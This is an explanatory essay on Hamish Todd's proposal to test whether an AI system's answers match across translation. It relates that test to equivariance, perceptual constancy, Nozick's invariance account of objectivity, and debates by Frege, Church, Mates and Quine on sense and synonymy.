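# Can consistent answers across translation and paraphrase show what an AI system means?

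## The proposal: ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers

An AI system has language equivariance when its answer to a question matches its answer to a translation of the question, allowing for the change of language. For example, a system that answers "yes" to a question in English has the property for that question if it answers "ja", rather than "nein", in German. Hamish Todd proposed the property as a way to find out what an AI system means, as distinct from the words it produces. Todd makes educational software and, according to *Hamish Todd's personal webpage*, campaigns for geometric algebra, a branch of mathematics. He made the proposal in *Alignment from equivariance II*, the second of two posts on LessWrong, an online forum for discussion of AI and reasoning. The first post sketches a way to make AI systems keep to moral rules, and the second offers the language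 test in response to an objection. Both posts are short and informal, and Todd labels the first a "research direction".

Todd has large language models in mind. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The network turns the text it receives into long lists of numbers (vectors) and produces new text piece by piece. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), also uses the term for models that handle images, computer code and commands to other software, but Todd's test needs only text.

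### Invariance, equivariance and commuting diagrams

Both posts borrow their central notion from computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. Take a program that looks at a photograph and names the animal in it. If someone shifts the photograph a little to the left, the fox in it is still a fox, and the program should still output "fox". The shift is a transformation, a rule that turns one input into another. When the output stays the same under a transformation, the program is invariant to it. With f for the program, x for the photograph and t for the shift:

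f(t(x)) = f(x)

If a program draws an outline around the fox, the outline has to shift when the photograph does, or it will be in the wrong place. This is called equivariance, which means that the output changes in the way that corresponds to the change in the input.

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x))

Here t′ is the change to the output that corresponds to t. Photographs and outlines are both pictures, so t and t′ look alike here, but they do not have to. *Equivariant neural networks*, a tutorial by Maurice Weiler, gives the example of a luggage scanner. Rearranging the items in a suitcase does not change whether it contains something dangerous (invariance), but labels that mark each item as safe or dangerous have to move with the items (equivariance). Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which t′ does nothing.

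A language model's answers can be invariant without being equivariant. *Twin Worlds* (2026) tests whether a model's answer comes from a text that the user supplies. The method replaces a name in the text with an invented one, such as Elian Voss, asks the question again, and swaps the original name back into the new answer. If the two answers then disagree too often, the system declines to answer. A model that ignores the text and recites something from its training data may give the same answer both times. It can then pass a test of invariance, but it fails the test of equivariance because the name in its answer did not change when the name in the text did.

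Mathematicians draw equations of this kind as a square of arrows. For Todd's language test the square looks like this:

```
"Should I do X?"    --- model answers --->    "yes"
       |                                        |
   translate                                translate
       |                                        |
       v                                        v
"Soll ich X tun?"   --- model answers --->    "ja"
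```

Two routes lead from the top left corner of the diagram to the bottom right. The route across and then down gets the model's answer in English and translates it into German. The route down and then across translates the question into German and gets the model's answer to that. If both routes end at the same word, the diagram commutes, and the model is equivariant for this question. The diagram does not commute if the lower arrow leads to "nein".

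### The objection from wording

Todd's first post uses squares like this to state moral rules. For example, if two stories about embezzlement differ only in the embezzler's name, the advice for each should be the same except for that name. If the advice is just to report "this person" to the police, it should be identical for both stories, so the requirement is simply invariance. Todd hopes that developers could one day build such rules into a network, as they already build networks to recognize an object wherever it appears in an image, but concedes that it is not obvious how to do this for a moral rule.

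Philip Kreer and Nicky Case found a problem when Todd presented the idea at a London centre for AI safety research. A rule of this kind connects particular sentences, and the model may represent a slightly reworded sentence in a completely different way internally. A rule that holds for "she embezzled the money" might then fail for "she quietly moved the firm's money into her own account". Todd describes the problem as one of syntax and semantics, because moral rules concern what is meant and language models, on Todd's account, operate on what is said. Todd thinks looking inside the model would not help, because all the sentences have become unreadable vectors.

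How serious this problem is depends on facts about models that the posts do not examine. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) starts from the more hopeful hypothesis that paraphrases land close together in a model's internal space while sentences with different meanings stay apart. If that is right, the cases that worried Kreer and Case are exceptions, though they still matter to anyone who wants a guarantee. Todd's solution does not require settling this, because it uses only questions and answers, not the vectors. A reader who replied to the post wanted to include the model's internal activity as well, and thought the hard part would be defining exactly what to measure.

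### The test, step by step

The short version uses a moral question of the form "should I do X?", such as "Should I report a colleague who embezzles money?" Todd calls the English question q_E and the German one q_G.

1. Ask the model q_E and note whether it answers "yes" or "no".
2. Ask the same model to translate q_E into German, which gives q_G.
3. Ask the model q_G and note whether it answers "ja" or "nein".
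4. Compare the answers. "Yes" and "ja" match, and so, by the same reasoning, do "no" and "nein".

If the answers match, the model is language-equivariant for that question. The test is based on the idea that if an agent speaks English and German, its moral beliefs should be invariant under translation from one to the other and back. The belief is invariant, but the answer that expresses it is only equivariant, because "yes" has to become "ja". Whatever stays the same while the words change is then the candidate for the content of the answer.

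Each question should go to the model separately, with nothing else in its context window (the text available to it when it answers). Todd sets this condition for the diagrams in the first post but does not repeat it in the second. The test still needs the condition, because a model with its earlier "yes" in the context window might copy that answer when responding to the German question.

Plenty of moral questions call for more than one word. For these Todd has a version in seven steps:

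1. Ask the English question, q_E.
2. The model gives an answer of several words, a_E.
3. Tell the model to translate q_E into German, which gives q_G.
4. Ask q_G.
5. The model gives a German answer, a_G.
6. Ask the model whether a_E is a reasonable translation of a_G, and the other way round.
7. If it answers "yes", count it as language-equivariant for this question.

In the short version a fixed table settles what counts as a match. Here the model settles it. The system under test answers the questions, translates them and marks the result, which makes this an extreme case of self-translation, a design in which the system produces its own translations. (In external translation, people or another system produce them.)

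A failure therefore does not show where the fault lies. Suppose a poor model translates "Should I bring my host a gift?" with the German word *Gift*, which means poison, then answers "yes" in English and "nein" in German. The test records a failure, although both answers are sensible and only the translation was wrong. Step 6 can produce the opposite error, a pass that hides a real disagreement. If the English answer advises going to the police at once and the German answer advises a quiet word with the colleague first, a lenient judge may still accept one as a reasonable translation of the other.

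Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, use a very similar square, but to define when a person can predict what a model will do. The downward arrows in their square translate the model's inputs and outputs into terms the person understands, and the bottom arrow is the person's mental picture of the model. Barbiero and colleagues warn that some of the many available translations are not sound. They define a sound translation as one that attaches different words, such as "black" and "noir", to the same objects. Todd's test has no such condition and uses whatever German question the model produces.

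Barbiero and colleagues also note that nobody can check every input. There are 2^100 possible black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. There are at least as many possible questions in English, so any judgment of a model has to be based on a sample. The natural way to report the result is a consistency score, the share of question pairs on which the answers match.

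### What the test is for

Todd wants to use the comparison both to detect the rules a model already follows and to let a developer state the rules it ought to follow. In both uses, the matched pair of questions represents a single question about meaning, which can then be placed in a moral diagram like the one about embezzlement. The comparison does not test moral truth, as Todd says outright, so a model that recommended fraud in both languages would pass.

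The post compares this to photography. Todd writes that equivariance gives access to an underlying "reality" that does not depend on "details" such as the angle of the camera. This idea has a long history in the philosophy of perception. Todd puts "details" in quotation marks because people decide what counts as a detail, and their decision varies with the setting. The first post gives the example of a program for satellite photographs that all share one scale. The program should not ignore size, or it may mistake a toy truck on a lawn for a real one. In holiday photos, you can learn little about a truck from its size in the picture.

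This concession matters more than its place in the post suggests, because if people choose which differences to ignore, the meaning they attribute to the model depends partly on that choice. Two people could reach different conclusions about what the same answers mean if only one of them treats politeness as a detail.

### The argument that models mean something

In a footnote to the second post, Todd responds to the common remark that language models cannot be intelligent because they are "just predicting the next token" (a token is a word or a piece of one). Todd thinks that if the remark means anything, it implies that models do not really mean anything by what they say. Todd does not know how often models are language-equivariant, but if they often are, that would be "a good argument" that they mean something independent of what they say.

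The remark about tokens is a somewhat dated description of how developers improve these systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from training after the first, predictive stage and from extra computation at the time of use. But the doubt about meaning does not depend on that description being up to date. Its best-known form is the 2021 "stochastic parrots" critique by Bender and colleagues, which *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) summarises as the worry that models recombine linguistic forms without any link to understanding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the strict view that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but does not learn that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers remain divided, and van Duijn and colleagues devote one section to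 the sceptical case and another to the replies.

Todd's argument takes up only a couple of sentences. Written out, it needs something like these steps:

1. If a speaker of English and German means something by an answer to a question, the speaker's answer to the translated question will usually match.
2. The model's translation is a meaning-preserving transformation: the German question asks what the English one asks.
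3. A system that meant nothing by its answers would match much less often.
4. Language models match often.
5. So language models probably mean something by their answers, independent of the words.

Todd calls the thought behind premise 1 intuitive and declines to justify it. Todd writes that a bilingual agent's beliefs *should* be invariant, which could be a prediction about such agents or a standard for them, and people often fall short of standards. Todd doesn't argue for premise 2 either. Premise 4 has to be tested by measurement, and Todd leaves open both whether it is true and how frequently counts as "often". Not all the results are favourable. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) found that models answered questions about the same content less well, on average, in 16 other languages than in English.

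The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Without it, the argument runs from "meaning leads to matching" and "there is matching" to "there is meaning", which is a fallacy. A match is evidence of meaning only to the extent that systems that mean something are more likely to match than systems that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that systems that mean something match 95 percent of the time. A single match then multiplies the odds of meaning by 9.5 if other systems would match 10 percent of the time, but by less than 1.06 if they would match 90 percent of the time. On yes/no questions, even a system that tossed a fair coin for every answer would match half the time. *A Categorical Analysis* rejects the step from matching to meaning, since it grants that models have systematic relations among their internal representations but denies that such relations amount to meaning.

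Three different claims are in play here, and the posts do not separate them.

- The evidence claim: passing the test is evidence that the system means something by its answers. This is the claim of the footnote, and the one that premises 1 to 3 support.
- The identification claim: the pattern of answers under transformations fixes what the system means. The main text of the post leans this way, in its hope for "an equivariance-based idea of what the agent means". It needs a further premise, that two systems with the same pattern of answers cannot mean different things.
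- The necessity claim: a system that fails the test does not mean anything stable by its answers. Todd never asserts this. It would follow if premise 1 had "always" in place of "usually", but then a tired bilingual who gave careless answers in one language would count as meaning nothing stable in either.

Someone can accept the evidence claim and reject the other two. A fever is evidence of infection, but it does not show which infection the patient has, and many infected people have no fever.

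Neither post defends premise 3 directly. The closest thing to a defence is the camera analogy. When photographs from several angles all fit a single table, the easiest explanation is that there is a table, and Todd treats two languages like two camera angles. Whether the analogy supports the premise depends on why agreement between viewpoints should count as evidence for a real object.

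## Why stability under a change of viewpoint is taken as a sign of something real

The camera analogy goes back to the study of vision. When someone looks at a round plate at an angle, its image on the retina (the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye) is an ellipse, but the plate still looks round. Psychologists use the term perceptual constancy for this tendency to see an object's shape, size or colour as the same even though the light reaching the eye changes a great deal.

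This is hard because different objects can produce the same image. The ellipse could come from a tilted round plate or an oval one seen face on. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of walking around a square table. Each image on the retina could have come from a table of some other shape, and the whole series could have come from a table that changes shape as the viewer walks. People see one square table because the visual system favours likely causes, and shape-changing tables are rare.

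Moving around helps because geometry links the views. When a round plate is viewed from some distance away, the ratio of its image's height to its width is the cosine of the angle of tilt. The ratio is 1 when the plate faces the viewer and 0.5 when it is tilted 60 degrees. An oval plate half as high as it is wide also gives 0.5 when seen face on. If the viewer then moves 60 degrees to face the round plate, its image becomes a circle, but the same move flattens the oval plate's image to a ratio of 0.25. Agreement between views is evidence that the plate is round because the views could easily have disagreed. Todd's premise 3 depends on the same feature, since it requires that systems that mean nothing would seldom match.

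Constancy allows some parts of an experience to change. The paper *perceptual constancy* observes that a person looking at a half-shaded coffee cup can see where the shadow falls. The person's response to the two halves must therefore differ somehow. The cup's colour seems constant (invariance), while the visible shadow moves with the light (equivariance). Todd's bilingual agent similarly has one belief and two words for it.

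### From constancy to representation

The philosopher Ernst Cassirer connected constancy with the mathematics of groups in a 1944 paper, *The Concept of Group and the Theory of Perception*. A group of transformations, such as rotations, is a collection in which combining any two gives another member, every one can be reversed, and doing nothing counts as a member. The mathematician Felix Klein had used groups to define kinds of geometry by what their transformations leave unchanged. Moving a triangle around on a page, for example, preserves its area. Corfield, in *invariance*, quotes Cassirer's view that the possibility of an object depends on forming "certain invariants in the flux of sense-impressions". On this view, perception is a search for constancy, which mathematics takes further. Cassirer also required a transformation to follow a rule that can be stated in general terms, a condition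 that translation will have trouble meeting.

Jagadeesh, Xiao and Livingstone (2024) tested whether brains use such rules in *Assessing equivariance in visual neural representations*. They showed a monkey images of 20 objects, each from 50 camera positions, and recorded from a brain area involved in recognizing objects. The recordings contained plenty of information about which object the monkey was seeing, but only weak evidence that the responses to different views were related by the same rotations as the cameras. That evidence was no stronger than in the raw pixels. Stable recognition therefore need not come from an internal copy of the geometry, at least in that area.

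Tyler Burge gave constancy a larger role in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). An amoeba reacts to light, but Burge denies that it perceives anything, because what happens at its surface is enough to explain the reaction. Perception, by contrast, can be accurate or inaccurate about something beyond the body. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

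Frogs illustrate Burge's point. A frog's feeding response depends on the size of the object, not the size of its image on the retina. Researchers once thought the response came from cells that react to small dark spots on the retina, but later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot cast by a large, distant object, but respond to a large spot cast by a small, close one. It is therefore natural to say that the frog registers something about the object.

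Adams and Maher reply that this is not enough for representation. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in body temperature, and it can go wrong, but Burge would not call it a representation. Adams and Maher see no reason why a response should become a representation merely because its cause is farther away. Requiring that the image on the retina vary doesn't help either, because a sphere has the same outline from every direction, and it would be odd if people could represent cubes but not spheres.

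Adams and Maher also think that a system which represents things in its own right must be able to change its behaviour when it is inaccurate. A person who thinks "I should shut my mouth" can do so, but a window that "should be shut" cannot shut itself. If they are right, what a language model does after giving conflicting answers in English and German may matter more than how often its answers match. Todd's test does not cover what the model does next, because it ends once the mismatch is recorded.

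### Nozick's objective facts

Burge's claim concerns perceivers, but Robert Nozick used the same idea to say what makes a fact objective. In *Invariances* (2001), he gives three marks of an objective fact: people can reach it from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds regardless of what anyone believes or wants. He thinks invariance explains all three, and defines an objective fact as "one that is invariant under all admissible transformations".

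His main example comes from Einstein's special theory of relativity. Suppose a clock on a spaceship ticks twice, and the pilot measures 4 seconds between the ticks. For the pilot both ticks happen in the same place. The ship passes a space station at 60 percent of the speed of light, and an observer on the station measures 5 seconds between the ticks. In that time the ship has travelled 3 light-seconds (a light-second is the distance light covers in a second). The two disagree about the time and about the distance, and neither has made a mistake. But both get the same result if they square the time and subtract the square of the distance:

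- Pilot: 4² − 0² = 16
- Station: 5² − 3² = 16

An observer moving past the station at the same speed in the opposite direction would measure 8.5 seconds and 7.5 light-seconds, and 8.5² − 7.5² is 16 again. The square root, 4, is the space-time interval between the ticks. Formulas called Lorentz transformations convert one observer's measurements into another's, and the interval is invariant under them.

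Colin McGinn, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, thought this showed much less than Nozick wanted. The 5 seconds depend on the observer's motion but not on the observer's mind, and anyone can check them. McGinn also objected to Nozick's reason for counting a bottle's shape as objective, which is that the shape stays the same when someone moves the bottle. The bottle's position likewise stays the same when someone dents it, but nobody would conclude that position is objective and shape is not.

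Physics may not support the inference that something is only an appearance because it varies between observers, either. Halvorson (2023), in *Invariance and ontology in relativistic physics*, treats a Lorentz transformation as a way to translate one observer's description into another's. Three lights can form an equilateral triangle for one observer and a triangle with unequal sides for another who is moving relative to the first. The sentence "there is an equilateral triangle" is true for one and false for the other, although their full descriptions are equivalent. A good translation does not always match a sentence with the one that looks most like it. For example, "water freezes at zero" is true in Celsius but false in Fahrenheit.

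Invariance is also easy to achieve when the change is irrelevant. Reutlinger (2021) notes in *Objectivity as Independence* that a person's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand moved on Mars, which hardly makes them objective. Reutlinger therefore restricts what may vary and says each time what the fact is independent of. Likewise, "language-equivariant" in Todd's test is an incomplete description unless it specifies the languages and the questions. A system that gives the same answers after a comma is removed has shown very little. Matching answers in English and German is a harder test, and matching them in Thai and Swahili as well is harder still.

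### Looking for what several answers share

In *Against All Likelihood*, David Lopez-Paz (2026), a researcher at Meta, applies Nozick's idea to language models. Training teaches a model which text is likely, but likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Unlikely things happen every day, such as someone winning the lottery, and a model would learn to say that Berlin is the capital of France if that claim appeared often enough in its training data. Lopez-Paz thinks people believe the capital is Paris because newspapers, teachers and encyclopedias all agree on it, and proposes judging a statement by whether it still holds when the source changes.

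The lottery example is weaker support than the Berlin example. Before the draw is announced, it is reasonable to give any particular person a low chance of winning, so giving a low probability to something that turns out to be true need not be a defect. The argument depends mostly on its second half.

The proposed procedure begins with a question, such as what illness explains a patient's symptoms. The model lists perspectives that might change the answer, for instance those of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. It answers from each perspective and is then prompted to extract what the answers have in common. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer. The established method is to ask the same question many times and take a majority vote, whereas this procedure changes the context and keeps only what the answers share. Lopez-Paz names language as one of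 the contexts that could vary, so asking in English and German would be one case of the procedure.

It is still a sketch, with no experimental results, and an earlier method built on the same principle had a mixed record. Invariant risk minimization, which Lopez-Paz and others introduced in 2019, trains a program to rely only on patterns that hold in every environment. A program that has seen most cows on grass and most camels on sand should learn to tell them apart by the animals' features, not the colour of the ground. Lopez-Paz concedes there was little evidence that the method beat ordinary training, but hopes language models will do better because they can write out their reasoning.

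Lopez-Paz also concedes that the different contexts of one model are not independent sources. Comparing them can expose an answer that depends on the question's framing, but not an error that runs through all the training data, which would appear in every context. To find such an error, Lopez-Paz recommends checking against other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

This matters less for Todd than for Lopez-Paz, because Todd wants to learn about the model itself. If a model has absorbed a false belief about France from its training data and expresses it in every language, its consistent answers are misleading about France but may be informative about the model. For the same reason, Todd's use of moral questions does not conflict with *Against All Likelihood*. Lopez-Paz doubts that normative questions have a single objective answer and suggests a different method for them that preserves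 disagreement, but a model could still hold a single view on such a question.

### Choosing what to ignore

All of this depends on which transformations are admissible. The philosopher van Fraassen argues in *Laws and Symmetry* that identifying the relevant features of a problem already identifies the transformations that leave it essentially the same. He illustrates the use of symmetry with a puzzle in which five bridges connect the banks of a river and some islands. Each bridge has a probability of one half of having been washed away in a storm. A traveller can cross if the remaining bridges form a path, and a boatman can sail through if enough bridges are gone.

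The bridges are arranged so that the boatman and the traveller face the same problem, except that the boatman wants bridges broken and the traveller wants them whole. So they have the same chance of success. The boat can get through exactly when the traveller cannot cross, so the two chances add up to 1, and each must be one half.

If each bridge had a 70 percent chance of surviving, the argument would fail, because swapping the traveller for the boatman would change the problem. Whoever makes the argument has to decide that the odds matter and that it doesn't matter whether someone walks or goes by boat, and that decision already determines which swaps are allowed.

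Whether two translations count as equivalent also depends on the tester's interests. German has two words for "you", the familiar *du* and the polite *Sie*, so a tester can use either in translating "Should you report a colleague?" only if they treat politeness as unimportant. Jenann Ismael and van Fraassen make a related point in *Symmetry as a Guide to Superfluous Theoretical Structure*, where they say that which structure is superfluous depends on one's interests. Parts of a sowing machine that are useless for sowing, for example, may still matter to a collector of antiques.

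This is a serious problem for the identification claim, that the pattern of answers fixes what the system means. To choose which translations to use, a tester must already have a view about which differences are differences in content, so the answers alone cannot fix that content. The problem is less serious for the evidence claim, because a match under a reasonable choice of translations might still be more likely if the system means something.

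Nozick's answer to the general worry was that scientists discover facts and admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other, as physicists did when they replaced the older rules for moving observers with Lorentz transformations. Something similar might work for translation, but physicists could learn from experiments that their transformations were wrong, and a tester needs a comparable way to check translations.

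### How far translation resembles moving a camera

Camera movements form a group. Turning a camera by 30 degrees and then by 40 is the same as turning it by 70, and turning it back by 70 restores the original view exactly. Translating a word into another language and back may not restore the original word. The English word "friend" can become *Freund* in German, and *Freund* can come back as "boyfriend". The philosopher Peter Kosso, whom Lopez-Paz cites, compares words to coordinates and the content of sentences to what stays the same when coordinates change. But a formula converts one set of coordinates into another, while no general rule of the kind Cassirer wanted converts English into German. Treating all sentences with the same meaning as a single item could repair the group, because a round trip would then only have to preserve meaning. But this requires already knowing which sentences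 mean the same, and philosophers dispute whether there is always a fact about that.

A viewer who doubts what they see can also pick up the plate and measure it. One can look up the capital of France, but that only settles whether the model's answer is right, not what the model means by it. There is no obvious way to check meaning as directly. Testers can collect more answers, watch what the system does, or examine its internal activity, but each of these needs interpretation too. On moral questions, even the facts are hard to check. *Moral gauge theory*, another post that borrows the mathematics of symmetry for AI alignment, says that nobody knows the correct symmetries because there is no measurable feedback "from the moral realm".

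Nozick did not extend his account to the contents of a mind. He writes that if he is thinking of a number, which number it is does not count as an objective fact, because there are not different routes to it. In a review, McGinn objects that other people can ask Nozick. This objection is useful to Todd, who also proposes to find out about a mind by asking, but it assumes that the person's words mean what they seem to mean. The dispute is over whether that assumption, which is usually safe with a human speaker, also holds for a language model.

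The greatest difference is that projection predicts how a plate will look from any angle, but no comparable theory predicts how an answer should change with the language. An image of the plate that does not fit the prediction is a sign that something is wrong with the hypothesis or the camera. But suppose someone asks a model which number to call for an ambulance, and it answers "911" in English and "112" in German. Both answers are sensible if the language is a clue to where the person lives, so whether the model passes the test depends on whether the tester expects identical numbers or allows for the country.

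The views in Todd's test are yes/no answers, which also carry much less information than photographs. A photograph can fail to fit a hypothesis in many ways, but a yes/no answer can fail in only one. Agreement between longer answers would be stronger evidence, as long as the comparison is strict.

Self-translation makes the analogy weaker still, because the model produces the second question itself. It is like asking someone who has seen a plate from one side to draw it from another, and checking whether the two pictures fit together. If they do, this suggests that the person has a coherent idea of the plate, but it does not show that there was a plate. The coherent idea is what matters for Todd's purpose, so self-translation may suit a test of meaning better than a test of truth.

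### Truth, representation and meaning

Constancy therefore supports different conclusions depending on what varies and what stays the same. Consistency of a model's answers across languages is weak evidence that they are true, because the model can make the same mistake in every language, such as naming Berlin as the capital of France.

Burge's claim would lead us to ask instead whether some state inside the model keeps track of France, or of its capital, while the text it receives varies. The analogy with the frog is imperfect, because a bug directly causes the spots on the frog's retina, whatever their size, but France does not directly cause the English and German questions. Those come from a user or, in the German case, from the model. The model is connected to France through the many texts in its training data that people wrote about the country.

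A conclusion about meaning does not require true answers or a state that works like perception. A person who wrongly answers "Berlin" in English and "Berlín" in Spanish to the same question has a false belief, but what they mean is clear. If the model's answers are evidence of meaning in the same way, that is because a system that merely reacted to words would probably have answered differently when the words differed so much. This reasoning works only if the question stays the same when the wording changes, and geometry does not help us decide whether it does.

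## Which changes of wording keep the meaning the same

To compare a model's answers in English and German, a tester needs pairs of questions that ask the same thing. Two questions can be about the same objects and still ask different things, as the German logician Gottlob Frege showed in 1892.

### Sense and reference

The morning star, seen before sunrise, and the evening star, seen after sunset, are both the planet Venus. The two names therefore have the same reference, the thing a name stands for. But "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "the morning star is the evening star" was a discovery in astronomy. Frege concluded that a name also has a sense, the way it presents the thing. The American logician Alonzo Church, who adopted the distinction, described sense as what people grasp when they understand an expression. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's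 *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, he added that they may have to investigate further to find out what the expression stands for.

Two sentences differ in sense if a rational person who understands both could accept one and doubt the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* uses the example of Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her coworker Clark Kent. She says "yes" when asked whether Superman can fly and "no" when asked whether Clark Kent can. She isn't inconsistent, because these are two different questions to her.

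A change of wording has to preserve sense as well as reference to keep the meaning the same. Translating "morning star" into German as *Abendstern* ("evening star") instead of *Morgenstern* changes the sense, although both words refer to Venus. Even when a translation is good, a speaker can give conflicting answers in the two languages. Pierre, a character invented by Kripke (1979), does not realize that "Londres" and "London" name the same city, so he believes that Londres is pretty and London is not.

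Frege's test and Todd's lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose a system answers "yes" to an English question and "nein" to its German counterpart. Someone applying Frege's test could take this as a sign that the questions differ in sense for the system, while someone applying Todd's would take it as a sign that the system has no stable view on a single question. To choose between these readings, the tester needs some other reason to think the questions mean the same.

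### Church's translation argument

In 1950 Church used translation to work out what reports of belief are about. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to explain belief in terms of sentences. On his analysis, "Columbus believed that the world is round" means roughly that Columbus was disposed to respond affirmatively to the English sentence "the world is round", or to a synonymous sentence in a language he spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Church's objection, which runs as follows:

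1. Translate the report of the belief into German: *Columbus glaubte, dass die Welt rund ist.*
2. Translate Carnap's analysis into German. The words "The world is round" stay in English, because the analysis is about that English sentence: *Columbus war bereit, den englischen Satz "The world is round" zu bejahen.*
3. A German speaker who knows no English learns from the first sentence what Columbus thought about the world. From the second, the same person learns only that Columbus would agree to some foreign words.
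4. So the two German sentences differ in meaning. Correct translation preserves meaning, so the two English sentences differ as well, and Carnap's analysis is wrong.

Church concluded that a belief relates a person to a proposition, which is the content a sentence expresses. Sentences in different languages can express the same proposition.

Church thought that the translation only made the point easier to see. Columbus's response to "the world is round" shows what he believed only if we also know that the sentence means in English that the world is round. If English speakers had swapped the words "round" and "square", a person who agreed with that sentence would think the world was square. Carnap answered that by "English" he meant a language defined by its rules of meaning, so a swap would produce a different language. Church granted that this might remove the objection about the missing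 fact, but he pointed out that a German philosopher would then explain the same belief with a German sentence, and so end up with a different analysis.

The translation method that Church (1954) credits to the philosopher C. H. Langford in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* is a precursor of Todd's test. In a late note to that paper, Church describes translation as a way to separate what is essential to a statement's meaning from what is accidental to its expression in one language. He writes that only the essential features are "invariant under translation".

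Church, though, took correct translations for granted and used them to find out what a sentence is about, whereas Todd hopes to find out what a system means from its answers. A model's "yes" to an English question is a disposition to respond to a sentence, the kind of fact Carnap started from. If Church is right, nobody can infer a belief from that disposition without a further premise about what the sentence means to the one who responds. A historian can supply that premise for Columbus from knowledge of the languages he spoke, but what the sentence means to a language model is the point in dispute.

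### Mates's objection

Translators often rely on synonyms, and it seems safe to assume that swapping one synonym for another leaves the meaning of a sentence alone. The philosopher Benson Mates argued in 1950 that this can fail when the sentence is about what people believe. Take "lawyer" and "attorney" as synonyms and compare:

- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
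- Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

The first sentence seems true. The second seems false, because some philosophers have doubted this. Yet the sentences differ only in which of two synonyms they use.

Church replied with another translation into German. He changed the example to "fortnight" and "a period of fourteen days", because German has no single word for a fortnight. Both translate literally as *Zeitraum von vierzehn Tagen*, so Mates's two sentences become the same German sentence. Saying in German that Mates doubts one but not the other is therefore a contradiction. Church concluded that Mates had no such doubt, whatever Mates might say. He thought Mates really doubted a claim about English words, namely that everyone who fits the description "believes that it lasted less than a fortnight" also fits the description with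 "a period of fourteen days" in place of "a fortnight".

Church rejected the objection that German may lack the means to express a difference that exists in English. German has no single word for "fortnight", but it also has none for a period of fifty-four days and six hours, and nobody considers that a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* defends him by comparing "fortnight" to the sign ≤, which saves space but adds nothing that mathematicians could not already say. But it also points out that Church never explained how someone who knows both English expressions could doubt even the claim about words.

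This dispute affects how to interpret the language test. Suppose a tester asks a model whether everyone who believes that a war lasted a fortnight believes that it lasted a period of fourteen days. The model might reasonably answer "not necessarily". In Church's German translation, the question contains the same phrase twice, so the answer is obviously "ja". The test records the different answers as a failure whether Church or Mates is right. If Church is right, the translation was exact and the model mistook a question about beliefs for one about words. If Mates is right, the translation lost something and both answers were fine.

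A tester can avoid most of this by leaving out questions about what people believe. But Church's footnotes show that he had to make choices even about his chosen pair. He rejected the usual German for "fortnight", *vierzehn Tage* ("fourteen days"), as not quite literal because it gives the wrong result for "three fortnights". He also had to decide, more or less arbitrarily, that "fortnight" means a period of fourteen days rather than two weeks, since dictionaries either did not settle this or disagreed.

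### Quine's circle

Logic might seem to offer a firmer basis than dictionaries. One could count two expressions as synonymous if it is impossible for one to apply without the other. Church has a counterexample from arithmetic, where n is a positive whole number:

- n is less than 3.
- There are positive whole numbers x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.

The statements "n is less than 3" and "xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for some positive whole numbers x, y and z" are both true when n is 1 (1 + 1 = 2) or 2 (3² + 4² = 5²), and both false for every larger whole number n. That the second is false for every larger n is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries to prove. A rational person could accept that no number above 2 is less than 3 and still doubt the theorem, so the two statements differ in sense by Frege's test, which asks whether someone could rationally accept one and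 doubt the other. Church therefore required the corresponding parts of two sentences to be synonymous, and left it to the rules of each language to specify which words are synonyms.

In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) doubted that anyone could explain what makes two words synonyms. His main target was the idea of an analytic statement, such as "No bachelor is married", which is true because of what its words mean, regardless of other facts. If we replace "bachelor" with "unmarried man", we get "no unmarried man is married", which is true whatever "man" and "married" mean. This explains why the original statement is analytic, but only if we already know that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms.

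Quine argued that looking up the definition does not help, because dictionary writers record synonyms that already exist in a community's usage. He made one exception for a new sign introduced purely as an abbreviation, because the person who introduces it makes it a synonym of the longer phrase.

Another suggestion is that synonyms are expressions we can swap in any sentence without making a true sentence false. Quine set aside cases such as "'bachelor' has less than ten letters", where the sentence is about the word. The harder case is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". If every animal with one organ also has the other, swapping the phrases makes no difference in most sentences, although they clearly differ in meaning. A sentence with "necessarily" does bring out the difference. It is necessarily true that creatures with hearts have hearts, but not that they have kidneys.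 However, "necessarily" must then mean something like "true because of the meanings of the words", which is the idea we were trying to explain. The three notions depend on one another:

- A statement is analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic.
- Two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never changes what is true, even in sentences with "necessarily".
- "Necessarily" makes a true sentence only when it is attached to an analytic statement.

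Quine said that this reasoning was not quite circular, but had the form of "a closed curve in space".

Grice and Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that people do draw a distinction here, whether or not anyone can define it. Listeners will doubt someone who says that a bachelor down the street speaks forty languages, but if the speaker says that the bachelor has a wife, they will wonder what "bachelor" is supposed to mean. Grice and Strawson suggested amending Quine's view to say that there is a difference but the people who draw it completely misunderstand what it consists in, and they thought he might accept this.

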